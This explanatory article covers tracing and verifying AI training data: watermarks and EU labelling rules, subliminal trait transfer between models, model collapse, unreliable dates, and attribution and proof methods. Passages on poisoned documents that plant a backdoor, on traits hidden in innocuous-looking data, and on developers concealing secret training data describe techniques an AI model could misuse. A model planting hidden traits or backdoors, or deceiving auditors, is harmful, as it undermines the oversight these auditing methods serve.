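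The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June to help companies comply. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories must combine at least two kinds of machine-readable mark where necessary, because no single method is reliable enough. They must also offer tools for checking the marks. In August, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model, Claude.

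Metadata can disappear when someone copies a paragraph into an email, whereas a watermark is part of the text. In one common design, a secret key divides possible words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words. If a program with the key counts 130, chance is a poor explanation, since fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain so many. Thorough paraphrasing replaces many of the favoured words and weakens the evidence.

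The law doesn't always require disclosure when people and models share the work. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that providers needn't mark output when the system only assists with editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Publishers must also put a visible label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An article may therefore have a machine-readable mark but no visible label.

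A valid mark is good evidence that a model was involved, but a missing one is only weak evidence of a human author, because the text may predate the rules, fall under an exception or come from a model whose user removed the mark. Web pipelines that extract only a page's text also discard any label in its code, so curators have to check for labels before extracting the text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

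Knowing that a model wrote an item matters partly because the model may pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. For several animals, the student began to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own favourite.

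van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and added actors, politicians and chess moves. In one test with Alibaba's Qwen, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no assigned preference. Inspecting the data would hardly have helped. A simple classifier that tried to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. But the effect varied widely, and one of the three models, Ministral, showed almost none.

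Data from ordinary tasks can carry such traits too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that traits transferred in all eight of its new tasks, including summarising text. In the summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers required the teacher and student to have the same base, meaning the same parameters before the teacher acquired its trait. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and J a matrix showing how each output responds to each parameter. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets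 the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with a different base has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments mostly support the condition, though not as an absolute rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters from a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. It shared the teacher's base model and reached 59.8% accuracy, a gain of 32.5 points. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control.

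*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different models, but most of it was weak. Its thousands of experiments used number lists and small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

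Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agreed that LoRA strengthens the effect. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student chose cats 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when they supplied far more lists. A large synthetic dataset may therefore be risky even for a developer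 who doesn't use LoRA.

For this reason, "machine" is too vague as a creator type. A developer reusing synthetic data needs to know which model produced them, its version and the base model it was built from. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, would also record the prompt. In these experiments, the prompt would have revealed the teacher's preference for cats, because the researchers created that preference with an instruction.

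A model's name can be hard to recover if nobody records it. In Armstrong (2026), *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, a classifier identified with 98.7% accuracy which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages and to 29.0% after it rewrote them in the style of company filings. A separate classifier could still tell the rewritten passages from human ones almost perfectly, so a curator might know that a machine wrote a passage but not which model it was.

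### Does synthetic data make models worse?

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the one before. They called this model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one hospital note in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this rate writes 1,000 notes for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

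$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

A successor trained only on those notes couldn't learn about the disease, and neither could any later model in the chain.

Critics replied that developers don't throw away all their human data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical setting if synthetic data replace all real data, but finds that keeping even 1% of real data makes collapse avoidable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says more cautiously that stability requires a sufficiently high share of real data. *Context Collapse* (2026), however, cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

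These results seem to conflict partly because researchers use the word "collapse" differently. For Shumailov and colleagues, a collapsing model gets worse with each generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses the term for a model that does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could improve every year and still count as collapsed.

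Checking synthetic data also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates questions, has a strong labeller supply verified answers, and adds these to all the earlier verified data. It then fine-tunes the original base model rather than the latest version, so errors in one version's parameters don't carry over to the next. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the published evidence of collapse in commercial models "mixed". Developers that can still buy or collect human text are unlikely to replace it completely with synthetic text. But a developer that wants to keep a minimum share of human text has to know which text is human.

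### Should a curator remove synthetic items?

Armstrong also tested whether information about an item's source helps to choose better training data. A small Qwen model generated 160 texts about financial risk, one of three selection rules kept 80 of them, and the model trained on those. The process ran three times. One rule kept the texts that were hardest for a source classifier to attribute to any one known source. Another kept the texts that were most predictable to a separate language model. The third chose texts at random.

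Armstrong then measured each model's perplexity on human text (higher is worse). Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round under the source rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule and 7.39 under random selection. The source and predictability selections had only about 36 of 80 texts in common, but the difference between their results was well within what chance could produce.

The rules may still differ in quality, because with five runs for each, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of about 1.5 points per round or more. A model had also written all the candidates, so Armstrong didn't test whether replacing synthetic texts with human ones would have helped. The study does show that a source classifier's score can change which items a curator keeps without clearly improving the model.

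Other evidence suggests that curators shouldn't delete synthetic data automatically. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining data, their model made far fewer misaligned choices. A curator can use the creator type to decide which risks to check for. With a synthetic hospital note, she might check for invented facts, missing rare diseases, and whether the model that wrote it shares a base model with the one being trained. If the note passes those checks and fills a gap in the data, keeping it may be better than deleting it.

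### Five dates for one document

A document's creation time is when someone first made it, but records often contain a different date under a similar name. The table traces an imaginary article on a beekeeping club's website.

| Date | Event | How the date can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Created: 4 May 2019 | A member writes the article | Her computer's clock is wrong, or she copied an older text |
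| Published: 12 May 2019 | The club puts it online | The site can display any date, and a redesign may reset it |
| Edited: 3 June 2023 | She adds a paragraph about hornets | The site may still show only the 2019 date |
| Collected: 20 November 2024 | A crawler saves the page | An old text looks new if the curator uses this date for its age |
| Trained on: March 2025 | A developer uses it in a training run | The same text may appear in other runs or stages |

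Some metadata formats record these dates separately. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *IPTC photo metadata properties* includes a field for a photograph's creation date. Vonderhaar and colleagues propose recording who collected, processed and labelled each dataset, and when.

A program can catch some mistakes by checking that the dates are in a possible order, such as that an article was written before it was collected. But a forger who wants new text to look old can choose dates that pass this check. The club controls the creation, publication and editing dates on its own website, while the crawler's operator records the collection date. The collection date is therefore harder for the club to forge, but like a trusted timestamp, it shows only that the text existed by then.

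Researchers often use an old date as evidence of a human author, since few people used language models to write before ChatGPT. Nakajima and Mizuno chose abstracts from before 2019 for this reason. This works for a journal's archive, but the owner of a web page can put a 2018 date on a text written last week. An old web page can also contain new material. Desai and colleagues excluded some pre-2022 web text from their human samples because AI-written summaries had been added to it.

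Detectors can make the same mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as proof that the text predated language models. On human documents that a model had rewritten, it judged the prose correctly 35.4% of the time when it did this, compared with 80.3% overall. But the dates may not have caused the errors, because the leading models' verdicts barely changed when Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026.

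### What a model's cut-off date leaves out

Developers usually announce a model's knowledge cut-off, which should be the date of the latest text in its training data. To test these dates, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues collected versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months and measured which versions a model predicted best (*Dated Data*, 2024). If a model best predicts the wording from early 2020, its effective cut-off for those articles is early 2020. The effective cut-off often differed considerably from the announced one.

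Cheng and colleagues gave two reasons. New web crawls contain many old pages, including copies of earlier Wikipedia articles, so text can be years older than its collection date. Deduplication also misses versions that differ slightly, so several old copies of an article remain in the data alongside the current one. A model can therefore describe an event from last year but give a town's population from five years ago. This matters to users because models score lower when their training data and the task come from different periods, as Longpre and colleagues found.

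The opposite mistake exposes a model to information from after its cutoff date. For *Time Machine GPT* (2024), Felix Drinkall and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from before a chosen date. Researchers can use such a model to test forecasting because its training data shouldn't include the outcome. The test is fair only if the dates are right. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model only on text written by 1930 and includes a novel from 1905, but the file is a 1990 edition whose introduction mentions the Second World War. The novel's creation date is correct, but the introduction needs its own date because the model could learn about the war from it.

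A question about the war can reveal such a leak, but a correct answer doesn't identify the file responsible. The researcher then has to search the training data for text newer than its label, and the date field won't help her because it is wrong.

### Six weeks with a faulty drafting tool

Suppose Northmoor discovers in 2026 that a note-drafting tool was faulty from 2 September to 13 October 2024. It sometimes listed a drug as a current prescription after the patient had stopped taking it. Staff and software produced 40,000 notes in those six weeks, and the tool wrote 6,000 of them. All 40,000 are in the training data.

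The safety team searches for notes with the creator type "machine" and a creation time in those weeks. But 10% of the tool's notes have the label "human", because some doctors pasted the draft into a window meant for their own typing. The search finds 5,400 notes and misses 600. A search by creation time alone finds all 6,000, along with 34,000 notes that the tool didn't write.

| Search | Notes found | Faulty tool's notes among them | Time to check at two minutes each |
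|---|---|---|---|
| Creator type and creation time | 5,400 | 5,400 (90% of the total) | 180 hours |
| Creation time only | 40,000 | 6,000 (100%) | About 1,330 hours |

Each extra condition makes a search quicker to act on but adds another way to miss something. The team should start with the narrow search, because it can withdraw those 5,400 notes from future training the same day. It shouldn't assume that the other 34,600 are safe. If the reviewers read 200 of these at random and can recognise the tool's style, the chance that they see at least one of the 600 is

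$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{600}{34{,}600}\right)^{200} \approx 97\%$$

If the team found one mislabelled note, they would know that the labels are unreliable and have reason to search more widely. The mislabelled notes may also have something in common. If most came from two busy wards, the team could read every note from those wards rather than all 34,600.

Deleting everything from the six weeks would be faster, but it would also remove 34,000 notes that the tool didn't write, and the model might then learn less about illnesses that were common that autumn. A temporary quarantine avoids this because the hospital can return notes to the dataset as reviewers clear them.

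Even a search by time can miss notes. If a clinic's computers lost their connection and the system recorded when notes were uploaded rather than when they were written, notes from 12 October could be dated 15 October. The team should extend the search by a few days on each side, and further if it isn't sure when the fault began. It can also search the tool's activity log, which may list drafts that doctors later pasted in as their own.

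### Intent, truth and borrowed accounts

Creator type and creation time would not show why a note is wrong. Suppose two doctors each write down ten times the correct dose, one by misplacing a decimal point and the other to corrupt the model. Both notes would have a human creator type and a correct creation time. A reviewer who finds the same wrong dose in 40 of one doctor's notes has more reason to suspect sabotage, though the doctor may have learned the wrong dose.

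Reviewers also can't tell from creator type and creation time whether a note is true. A drafting tool may copy a dose correctly from the prescribing system while a tired doctor mistypes it. If reviewers check only machine-written notes, they will miss the doctor's error.

A record can also mislead when someone else uses an honest person's account. If someone steals a heart specialist's password and writes a false note at 02:14 on a Sunday, the record will have the right creator type and time but name the wrong person. The time could help clear the specialist if the hospital's staff rota shows that she was on holiday. Without the rota or another independent record, the investigator would probably start by withdrawing the specialist's genuine notes.

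## Can training inputs be traced or checked from the model itself?

A record of training data can show which examples a model learned from, but not which of them led it to write a particular sentence. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary health system that uses an assistant fine-tuned on old visit notes to draft new ones. The assistant may be leaving out follow-up care after abnormal test results. With a good audit trail, the safety team could find out which version each clinic used and which dataset that version was trained on. But if the dataset contains a million notes, the team still wouldn't know which of them, if any, caused the omissions.

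A written record is also reliable only if whoever keeps it is honest. A company that fine-tuned its model on a competitor's private files is unlikely to list them. An outsider who doubts the list has to test the finished model, or ask the developer for evidence that the developer could have produced only by training the model as claimed.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out whether a training example affected a model's answer is to retrain the model without that example and compare the answers. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

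Suppose training has found the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. At the lowest point, the examples' gradients, each a list of how the loss responds to every parameter, cancel out. Removing one example, z, upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move a little to restore it. If f is some measure of the model's output, the removal changes f by about

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

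L(z, θ) is the loss on the removed example z, and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that shows how the gradient of the average loss changes as each parameter changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient imbalance caused by removing z into a change in the parameters. ∇f is the gradient of f, and ⊤ means multiplying ∇f by that change entry by entry and adding up the results. If f is the log-probability of the assistant's sentence and Δf is negative, the sentence would have been less likely without z.

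The estimate is good only if removing the example is a small change. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the dose it predicts for every patient, and its loss on a note is half the squared difference between θ and the dose in the note. Four notes give 10 mg and a fifth wrongly gives 100 mg, so training sets θ to the average, 28 mg. H is 1, and if f is the predicted dose, ∇f is also 1. The gradient for the wrong note is 28 − 100 = −72, so the formula gives a fall of 72/5 = 14.4 mg when that note is removed, to 13.6 mg. The true answer is 10 mg. With 999 correct notes and one wrong one, the formula gives a fall of 0.0899 mg, and the true fall is 0.09 mg.

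For a large language model, the calculation is far too big to do exactly. H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have about 64 billion billion entries, or over 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. The method also requires a gradient for every document searched, which takes about as much computing as training on those documents once. Researchers therefore use a simplified H, compress the gradients and search only some of the data. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used such shortcuts on models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the larger models, the highest-scoring passages often shared the output's theme rather than its wording.

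The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest point of a single loss function. Developers usually stop training before that point, and they train in stages with different data and objectives. In 2024, Zhe Li and colleagues tested influence functions on large language models and found that they performed poorly in most settings.

Repetition also makes poisoned documents harder to trace. If 250 documents all train the same backdoor into a model, removing one leaves 249 with the same effect, so each may appear almost harmless. An investigator would have to score suspicious documents as a group, which requires already having some idea of which ones belong together. She can still use influence scores to list suspicious documents, then train a small model with and without them to see whether the behaviour changes.

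### Searching for the same words

If the training text is available, an investigator can search it. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 for its open Olmo models. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the documents that contain them.

The search is fast because the institute built a sorted index of every position in the text, ordered like a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the index, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. A lookup in 4.6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the data behind one of these models, takes about 43 steps. OLMoTrace looks for the longest matching passages, gives priority to those with rare words, and returns results within seconds. Outsiders can't run this search for a closed model because they don't have its training text,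 though its developer could.

A training document that matches a model's output didn't necessarily cause it. Suppose a chatbot writes that "the old queen leaves the hive with about half of the workers", and OLMoTrace finds the sentence on a beekeeping club's page. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages that word it differently, and then deleting the club's page would make no difference. The matching document might even quote a false claim to correct it. OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output.

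Text search can also miss training data that influenced an answer. A Welsh page about bees could influence an English answer without sharing a sentence with it. In the experiments on subliminal learning, training on lists of numbers gave a model a preference for cats, and searching for the word "cats" would not have found those lists.

A text-search match proves that the words were in the training data, which an influence score can't do. If a model reproduces 50 unusual words in a row and only one document contains them, copying is by far the most likely explanation. Text search is therefore more useful for resolving disputes about copying than for investigating why a model gives bad advice.

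### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can also prepare for such questions before training. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each dataset a tag and trained the model on two versions of every example. One was an ordinary question and answer, and the other had a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimised the loss on both, with a setting for how much the tagged version counted. The model learned to add a tag when the marker was present and to answer normally when it wasn't. The marker works like a backdoor trigger that the developer has added for a useful purpose.

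The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets. They used four datasets for fine-tuning, which covered invented authors, patients' questions to doctors, common misconceptions and harmful requests. They used the fifth, on hazardous science, for reinforcement learning. A tag counted as correct if it named the dataset that the test question came from.

| Method | Correct source, Llama-3-8B | Correct source, Qwen-3-8B |
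|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.04% | 57.15% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.40% | 94.18% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 97.95% | 98.57% |
| DebugLM | 95.89% | 95.68% |

DebugLM was therefore slightly less accurate than a small classifier that anyone with the datasets could train afterwards. But it remained accurate when the researchers turned two datasets into multiple-choice tests and allowed only a letter as the answer, which left methods that compared answers with the training data almost no text to compare. Mo and colleagues conclude that the model had linked its knowledge to the source. However, DebugLM also processes the question, and the five datasets cover such different subjects that the question alone may identify the right dataset.

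The DebugLM evaluation didn't test whether the named dataset had caused the answer, which would require training the model again without that dataset. For example, a patient's question about a fever belongs with the medical conversations, so the medical tag counts as correct even if the model learned the answer during pretraining. In another test, each question required facts from two sources. DebugLM succeeded over 99% of the time, but a test counted as a success if both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts, even if wrong tags appeared too.

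The developer can also put a dataset's tag in front of a question to make the model refuse anything related to that dataset. In the tests, the models refused nearly all questions about the chosen dataset and hardly any others. A hospital could use this to contain a suspicious set of notes while it investigates, although the model would still have learned from them. The effect on ability was mixed. Llama scored 68% on hazardous science, compared with 75% after ordinary training, but its scores on the other four datasets rose.

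The method depends on the developer having the right tags. If Northmoor, the invented hospital, bought machine-written notes and filed them with its doctors' notes, the model would learn to attribute the purchased notes to the doctors. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately fine-tune a model to give false tags. The method can't help with models already trained, and the researchers don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. Their most detailed test used 199 tags, one for each invented author.

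### Was this document used?

A writer who suspects that a company trained on her article normally can't search its data or choose its tags. Membership inference tries to answer her question from the model's behaviour. A model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't, so a low loss on the article is a sign that the model has seen it. Some text is easy for any model to predict, such as a standard legal notice, so a better test subtracts the loss of a reference model that hasn't trained on the article:

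$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Here x is the article, and a low score suggests that it was in the target model's training data. To calculate the losses, the tester needs the probability that each model gives to each token, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

Tests of whether a model trained on a particular document are weak because most pretraining documents are used only once or a few times, which changes the model's loss on them by much less than loss normally varies between documents. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings on models pretrained on the Pile. Some earlier results looked better because the documents the model hadn't trained on were newer than those it had. Recent names and events can then be enough to tell the two groups apart, even if the test can't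 detect training.

A membership test can identify the wrong text as training data. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on paraphrases of conversations from an online clinic. They then tested the original conversations and ChatGPT-written ones that the model hadn't trained on. The clinic's conversations scored 0.411 and ChatGPT's scored 0.115, so the test wrongly identified ChatGPT's as the training data. The researchers explain that ChatGPT's text was simpler and therefore easier to predict.

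Jie Zhang and colleagues have argued that membership inference can't prove a model was trained on someone's data, because nobody knows how often the test would wrongly flag a model that wasn't. To measure that error rate for her article, a writer would need similar models trained on the same data without the article. She could avoid this problem by generating 1,000 random serial numbers before publishing and inserting one of them, chosen at random, in the article. If a model wasn't trained on the inserted number, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it would assign that number the highest probability of the 1,000. But quality filters or paraphrasing may remove the number, and the method doesn't work for an article that is already public.

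### Testing a whole collection

A publisher can combine thousands of weak signals. Suppose training on an article lowers its loss by 0.05 on average, while the losses of different articles have a standard deviation of 0.5. Even the best threshold would be right about a single article only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Now suppose the publisher has 4,000 articles, puts a random half online and keeps the rest private. It can compare the average loss of the two halves:

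$$z = \frac{0.05}{0.5}\sqrt{\frac{2{,}000}{2}} \approx 3.2$$

Here z is the difference between the averages divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. If the model had trained on neither half, a difference this large in the expected direction would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined several membership tests, which assess whether a model trained on a given text. They correctly distinguished the parts of the Pile that a model had trained on from comparable parts it hadn't, with no false positives. A publisher using this method would need private articles comparable to its public ones. If it had kept back only the articles its editors rejected, a difference in quality could produce the same result as training. Most publishers have no such set of private articles, because they put everything they can online.

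### Fingerprints that survive paraphrasing

The method that Huang and colleagues published in August 2026 tests whether a model's answers resemble a sample of the owner's data in both meaning and choice of words. The auditor needs only that sample, typically 2,000 items, and the ability to ask the model questions, not token probabilities or the exact documents that the developer used.

The auditor first needs typical answers from the model. Asking about medicine would make almost any model's answers resemble a medical dataset, so the program begins with blank or neutral prompts. It then turns the answers into new questions, with small random changes to explore nearby topics, until it has about 2,000 answers.

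Next, the program gives each word w a relevance score:

$$r(w) = \sqrt{f_D(w)}\,\log\frac{f_D(w)}{f_L(w)}$$

f_D(w) is the word's frequency in the dataset and f_L(w) is its frequency in general language. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the dataset but only one in 100,000 elsewhere scores about 0.15, while a word that is equally common in both scores zero. The program uses these scores to compare vocabularies and to give more weight to distinctive sentences when it compares meanings. The final result is the similarity in meaning divided by a penalty for differences in vocabulary.

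The vocabulary penalty matters because two medical datasets can cover the same topics. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on articles from a medical wiki, then compared its answers with those articles and with an unrelated set of medical flashcards. The answers were nearly as similar in meaning to the flashcards (0.758) as to the wiki articles (0.785). But the vocabulary penalty was 1.003 for the wiki and 1.845 for the flashcards, which gave final scores of 0.783 and 0.411.

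With a threshold of 0.5, the method separated the owner's data from the unrelated data in tests on three models and three pairs of medical or legal datasets. Huang and colleagues report that it detected 95.62% of real uses and wrongly reported use in 4.38% of cases where the data had not been used. They averaged these figures over a range of thresholds that had worked well in the same experiments, so accuracy on new datasets may be lower. Even at the reported rate, an owner who tested 200 models that had not used the data would wrongly flag about nine of them. They also propose a stricter rule, under which the auditor resamples the data repeatedly and reports use only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

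The method still worked after a language model paraphrased the training data. Comparisons with the owner's data scored between 0.525 and 0.842, while comparisons with unrelated data scored no more than 0.481. However, the instructions required the language model to keep all the information, leave personal details unchanged and use equally complex vocabulary. A thief willing to lose some detail might hide the source better. In another test, a tool altered more than half of the text, and the lowest score for the owner's data fell to 0.514, just above the threshold.

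Some of the datasets may also have been unusually easy to recognise. The most distinctive words in the online clinic's data included "ChatDoctor", the name of the research dataset that contained it. The legal test compared Delaware judgments with Arizona ones, which often name the state. Notes from two hospitals whose doctors trained together could be much more similar. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish datasets with the same statistical patterns, and that the evidence weakens if the stolen data are a small part of a larger mixture. A positive result therefore shows that the model learned from data like the owner's, and the owner needs other evidence that nobody else could have supplied them.

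The same technique can help someone spy on a developer. When the researchers trained models on different mixtures of Delaware and Arizona judgments, the correct proportions scored highest each time. Their neutral prompts also extracted personal information from the training data. A data owner who hires an auditor to protect patients' records should therefore control what happens to the answers the auditor collects.

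### Proofs made during training

A developer can collect evidence during training to support its claims about the data it used. In proof-of-learning, a method introduced in 2021, the developer periodically saves copies of the model and records which data it used between each copy and the next. A verifier then repeats some of these training segments and checks that each produces nearly the same parameters as the developer's copy. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes how a public trust that licensed data could use this method to check that a developer had trained only on that data.

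*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) also identifies difficulties with repeating training segments to check them. Repeating every segment means repeating the whole training run, and developers may not want to reveal copies of their model. Checking only some segments takes less computation but is less reliable. If a developer used secret data in 10 of 1,000 segments, a verifier who repeated 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, rising to 89% with 200. Unless the developer used software that gives identical results on every computer, the verifier also has to allow for small numerical differences, which might conceal a small deception.

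A developer could also train on secret data before the recorded run begins and present the result as a newly initialized model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number a program uses to generate the initial parameters and other random choices. The verifier can then regenerate the initial parameters and check that they contain no earlier training. The paper introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model.

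Their other check uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to the data it has just trained on. Its loss on a document falls when it trains on that document, then rises partway back as it trains on other data. If the developer claims to have used a document between two saved copies of the model, the verifier can look for this dip, which takes far less computing than repeating the training. But she can test only documents she has, so the check is better at exposing documents the developer falsely claims to have used than at finding ones it left off the list.

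Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. Most of the developer's extra work is saving copies of the model and training records, while the verifier's work depends mainly on how many training segments she repeats. The main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so it is uncertain how much work the checks would take, or how reliable they would be, for today's leading models.

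### Proofs that keep the data private

A verifier would need the patients' notes to repeat the training, but Northmoor couldn't share them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Its program turns the rules of a training step into equations, then proves that it has numbers that satisfy them all, without disclosing the numbers.

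Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, designed such a system for LoRA fine-tuning. Before training, the developer publishes three commitments:

- The root of a Merkle tree containing a hash for each example, calculated from its text, source, licence and processing history.
- The hash of the starting model, which must be public.
- The hash of a list of rules, including the training settings and limits on each category of data.

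During training, the program produces a proof for each step and gradually combines these proofs into one. The verifier uses the final proof to check that every example came from the committed dataset, every update followed the declared settings, no category exceeded its limit, and the steps form an unbroken chain from the starting model to the finished one. If the developer swapped in an unregistered note or changed the learning rate halfway through, the proof would fail.

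Proving a training step took 16.8 seconds on a server with several graphics cards, or 31.2 seconds with a LoRA addition twice as large. With the smaller addition, proving one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take about 14.6 hours if the server proved the steps one after another. Checking the final proof took 181 milliseconds on a laptop. Proof systems work with whole numbers and approximate some of the model's calculations, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

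These results need confirmation. Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model or give its size, so readers can't tell whether the timings apply to a model large enough to be useful. The method would also take much more computation to apply to pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes some other cryptographic training certificates as restricted to tiny architectures. It instead proposes quick fingerprints of the model's state at each step, intended to prove that a developer used certain data and didn't use other data. Proof that data wasn't used would matter to a patient who opted out, because most statistical tests can only provide evidence that a model did use something.

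### True proofs about false labels

A valid proof shows that the developer trained on the data it committed to, but not that the developer described the data honestly. In one of Akgül and colleagues' tests, the rules limited examples tagged as medical to 5% of each pass, and the system proved that training had stayed within the limit. If someone had tagged medical records as "general", the proof would still have been valid.

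A developer can also rewrite data it has no right to use and commit to the new version. The proof would correctly show that the model trained on the rewritten text, but not where the text came from. The proof also covers only the fine-tuning, not what the starting model had already learned. To check a label, an auditor has to examine some of the training examples and compare them with outside evidence, such as a vendor's contract or the hospital's own logs.

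The table compares the methods, including the access that each one requires.

| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Parameters and training data | Which examples made this output more or less likely? | Poor estimates for large models; repeated examples hide one another's effect |
| OLMoTrace | The full training text | Where do these words appear in the data? | A match may not be a cause, and a cause may not match |
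| DebugLM | Control of training, with a tag for every dataset | Which dataset does the model associate with this answer? | Wrong or forged tags |
| Membership inference on one document | Usually token probabilities | Was this document used? | Weak signal and an unknown rate of false accusations |
| Membership tests on a collection | Token probabilities and comparable unseen documents | Was this collection used? | Unseen documents that differ in date or quality |
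| Distributional fingerprints | The model's answers and a sample of the owner's data | Did fine-tuning use data like these? | Similar data from elsewhere; stolen data that are a small part of a mixture |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | The developer's seed, data and saved copies of the model | Did the declared data produce this model? | Secret data in segments that nobody repeats |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | The developer's cooperation from the start, but not its data | Did fine-tuning use only the committed data and follow the declared rules? | False labels; unknown data in the starting model |

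## What must developers record and disclose by law?

A developer can refuse to produce a cryptographic proof or to show anyone saved copies of its model, unless a law requires it to. Legislators can require the developer to publish information, or to keep records and show them to an official on request. Published information has to be short enough to read and safe for competitors to see. An official with a duty of confidentiality can read a vendor's contract, a list of rejected sources or the training data itself. The European Union uses both methods, while California's main law on training data requires only publication.

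### Europe's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained each model on. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Releasing a model openly doesn't exempt its provider. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers every stage of training.

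| Part of the template | What the provider states | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Types of content, size in broad bands, latest collection date | Exact size |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a description of the rest | Which items it kept |
| Licensed and other private data | Whether it has licences, and for what types of content | Licensors' names and prices |
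| Pages from its own crawlers | The crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and smaller domains |
| User data | Which of its services supply data | Individual users |
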